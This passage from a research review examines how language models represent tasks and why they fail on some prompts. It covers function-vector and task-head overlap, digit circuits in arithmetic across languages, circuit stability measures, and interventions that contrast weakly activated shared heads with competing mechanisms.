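The low overlap is compatible with the 73% that Yang and colleagues found, because the two studies selected heads differently. Davidson and colleagues chose heads by their average effect over about 50 tasks, which favours heads that matter for many of them. Yang and colleagues chose heads separately for each task, based on the words the heads produced. In Llama 3.1 8B, the lexical task heads and the top 20 function-vector heads were mostly different. The model seems to represent a task in more than one way, and the amount of sharing between prompts depends on which representation researchers examine. Davidson and colleagues also note that their method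 could have missed a common representation.

### Overlap and accuracy in arithmetic

Function vectors and lexical task heads both concern how a model recognises a task. De Varda and colleagues experimented with sums in digits and in number words, and their results connect accuracy with the later step of producing the answer. In the table, "digit circuit" means the top 1% of MLP neurons for sums in digits.

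| Language of the sum | Average overlap with the digit circuit | Median accuracy | Correlation of overlap and accuracy across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.145 | 36.4% | 0.75 |
| Spanish | 0.078 | 17.9% | 0.58 |
| Italian | 0.069 | 6.8% | 0.47 (not significant) |

The ranking of the languages by overlap was the same in every model and matched their ranking by accuracy. Within a language, models with more overlap also tended to be more accurate, but with only 13 models, these correlations are imprecise. By the standard formula, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation is about 0.34 to 0.92 for English and −0.11 to 0.81 for Italian. The Italian result could reflect no relationship or one as strong as in English.

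The models are not independent either, because several come from the same family. A model trained on more Italian text, for example, might have both higher overlap and better accuracy without one causing the other.

For each individual sum, De Varda and colleagues also added up the estimated effects of all the neurons in the digit circuit on the model's answer. The total, which they call the loading, is roughly the share of the model's preference for its answer that comes from the digit circuit. Loading was higher on sums the model got right. Among the models where this correlation was significant, the median correlation was 0.38 in English, 0.32 in Spanish and 0.29 in Italian.

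The model was nearly always wrong when the loading was low, and although it was more likely to be right when the loading was high, it still often failed. Using the digit circuit therefore seems close to necessary for a correct answer but does not guarantee one.

In Llama 3.1 8B, loading predicted correctness at least as well as probes trained to do so. A simpler measure, the model's uncertainty about its next token, did slightly better in English and much better in Spanish and Italian. Loading still added information beyond that measure in all three languages.

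Higher accuracy on digits might have explained these results, so the researchers also tested Llama 3.1 8B on sets of sums that it answered with 80% accuracy in every format. On these sets, a circuit found in any format predicted which sums the model would get right in every other format. But a circuit found only on digit sums that the model had got wrong barely predicted correctness, with correlations between −0.05 and 0.11. The model may use different neurons when it fails, but this circuit was probably noisier because it came from only 400 sums, compared with 1,600 for the circuit from correct answers.

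### What the arithmetic intervention tested

The loading is an estimate from attribution patching, so de Varda and colleagues also changed the activations directly. They ran the model on a sum with its signs reversed, such as "forty-four minus twenty-two", and set the neurons in the digit circuit to their activations on "forty-four plus twenty-two". They measured how far this moved the model's preference back towards its answer to the original sum.

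In 35 of the 38 combinations of model and language, the shift was larger on sums that the model normally got right. Random sets of neurons had a much weaker relationship with accuracy. The experiment therefore confirms that the digit circuit has more influence on the answer when the model succeeds.

It does not show that low influence causes the failures. If a model misread the Italian word for 22, for instance, the digit circuit might receive unsuitable input and have little effect, and the model might answer wrongly. Strengthening the circuit would not help, because the misreading happened before the circuit acted. Testing the cause would require increasing the circuit's activity on sums that the model got wrong and checking whether its answers improved, which the researchers did not do. Naganna and colleagues did repair wrong answers using neurons shared between forms of arithmetic, but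 their repair may have inserted the finished answer.

### Circuit stability

Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, proposes a more general measure. A model that had learned one method for a task should use much the same circuit on every version of it. Instead of deciding which edges belong to a circuit, Sun gives every edge in the model a score:

importance of an edge = average over prompts of (error without the edge − error of the intact model)

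The researcher then divides a task into subtasks, such as additions with numbers of different lengths, and compares the scores:

stability = average over pairs of subtasks of the rank correlation between their edge scores

A rank correlation is 1 if the edges have the same order of importance in two subtasks and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. If the task can be divided in several ways, the measure uses the division with the lowest average correlation. Using rank correlation avoids a cutoff, but it gives the order of unimportant edges as much weight as the order of important ones. Gemma 2 2B has more than 79,000 edges by Sun's count, and most probably have little effect on any one task, so noise in their scores could lower the correlation considerably.

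The first of three case studies used addition in Gemma 2 2B. Each number had between one and eight digits, which gave 64 subtasks. Sun linked subtasks whose scores had a correlation of at least 0.6, which produced about five groups. Additions with a longer first number fell into a different group from those with a longer second number. Since 12 + 345 and 345 + 12 have the same answer, Sun took this as a sign that the model handled the two orders differently. The model was also usually more accurate when the first number was longer, and the two orders differed in accuracy by more than 20% in some cases.

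The separate groups are consistent with this gap but do not predict which order will be easier. At a threshold of 0.4, all 64 subtasks formed a single group, so the circuits still had much in common. The direction of causation is also unclear, because the model's failures on some subtasks may partly cause the differences in edge scores.

In the second case study, phi-1.5, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, evaluated logical expressions. Adding brackets to an expression that contains only "not" and a truth value does not change the answer. But the model used measurably different circuits with and without brackets, and adding them reduced its accuracy by 40%.

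Circuits also differed when the expressions included "and" or "or", but brackets had little effect on accuracy in these cases. Sun considers different circuits appropriate here because brackets can change the order of evaluation and therefore the answer. This is reasonable, but then a difference between circuits predicts failure only if the researcher already knows that the two versions should have the same answer.

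The third case study tested Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B on judging whether statements about sport were plausible. Prompting the models to write out their reasoning before answering (chain-of-thought prompting) raised both accuracy and stability. The task had no natural subtasks to compare, so Sun divided the questions into five random groups. Sun acknowledges that stability then measures how much the edge scores vary between samples. Chain-of-thought responses are longer, so the scores are averaged over more tokens, which could make them more consistent even if the model worked out its answers in the same way.

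All three cases connect stability with behaviour, but Sun did not test whether making a circuit more stable changes accuracy. Chain-of-thought prompting changed stability and accuracy at the same time.

### Weaker activation or different parts

The two explanations of a failed prompt predict different results from the same tests:

| Test on a failed prompt | If the shared parts are too weakly active | If the model uses different parts |
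|---|---|---|
| Measure the shared parts | Less active than on successful prompts | Possibly as active as usual |
| Restore their usual strength | The answer becomes correct | The answer stays wrong |
| Remove parts that promote the wrong answer | Little change | The wrong answer becomes less likely |

The repairs by Yang and colleagues support the idea that poor answers come from weak activation of the shared heads. But the repairs scaled up the heads' average activations, and a strong enough signal could outweigh a competing mechanism even if the heads had been working normally. Restoring the heads only to their usual strength would be a better test of the cause.

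*Paths Not Taken* (2025) reports a similar repair across languages. Models recall facts through a pathway that English prompts activate well but prompts in other languages sometimes activate too weakly. Adding a vector derived from worked examples strengthened the step that passes along information about which fact the question asks for, and the model then answered more questions correctly in other languages.

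Removing components gives evidence for the other explanation. *When Context Changes* (2026) used prompts that repeatedly replace a value. The model should give the latest value but sometimes gives an old one. Removing heads that promote old values corrected 38.4% of errors on prompts not used to select the heads, compared with 8.7% for random heads from the same layers. *Scaling Reasoning Hop Exposes Weaknesses* (2026) studied multi-step reasoning and found that removing a single head that promoted errors could correct a wrong prediction without disturbing correct ones. *Failure by Interference* (2025) similarly attributes mistakes in closing brackets to faulty mechanisms that overpower sound ones.

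If removing a competing mechanism is enough to correct an answer, the parts that produce the right answer must already have been working. These results therefore suggest that when the model fails, it runs the shared mechanism and a competing one together, and the competing one has more influence. They count against the idea that the model switches to an entirely different circuit.

*Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether published and automatically found circuits for the IOI task reproduce GPT-2 small's mistakes as well as its correct answers. When everything outside the circuit was replaced by its average, the circuits gave the model's answer on 97.3% to 99.5% of the prompts the model got right, but on only 11.4% to 41.7% of those it got wrong. There are only two names to choose from, so the circuits usually gave the right name on the prompts the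 full model got wrong.

Errors may simply be decisions with smaller margins, which any disturbance could reverse. When Zhang and colleagues compared correct and incorrect answers with similar margins, the difference narrowed for some science questions in larger models but remained in every IOI circuit. They then made 63 additions to the 26-head circuit, each a head at a particular token position. On 26,000 new prompts, including 225 errors, the additions raised the share of errors reproduced from 14.2% to 75.1%, while agreement on correct answers fell by only 0.41 percentage points. Random additions of the same size and shifting the scores towards the wrong name both did less well.

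Parts outside the usual circuit therefore matter for most of these mistakes, but they can act through the parts inside it. In one example, the added heads changed what the S-inhibition and name mover heads attended to, and the answer changed from "Sara" to "Courtney". Someone who measured only the name mover heads might have concluded that they attended too weakly to the right name, while someone who listed the active heads would have concluded that the circuit was different, and both descriptions would have been accurate.

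The interventions suggest that models fail on some simple recall prompts because the shared heads activate too weakly. In tasks where a model has to track changing information or choose between names, they suggest that other parts of the model compete with the shared heads. Researchers could test both explanations on the same failed prompts by strengthening the shared heads, to no more than their usual level, and separately suppressing the competing parts. This would show how often each change is enough to correct the answer.
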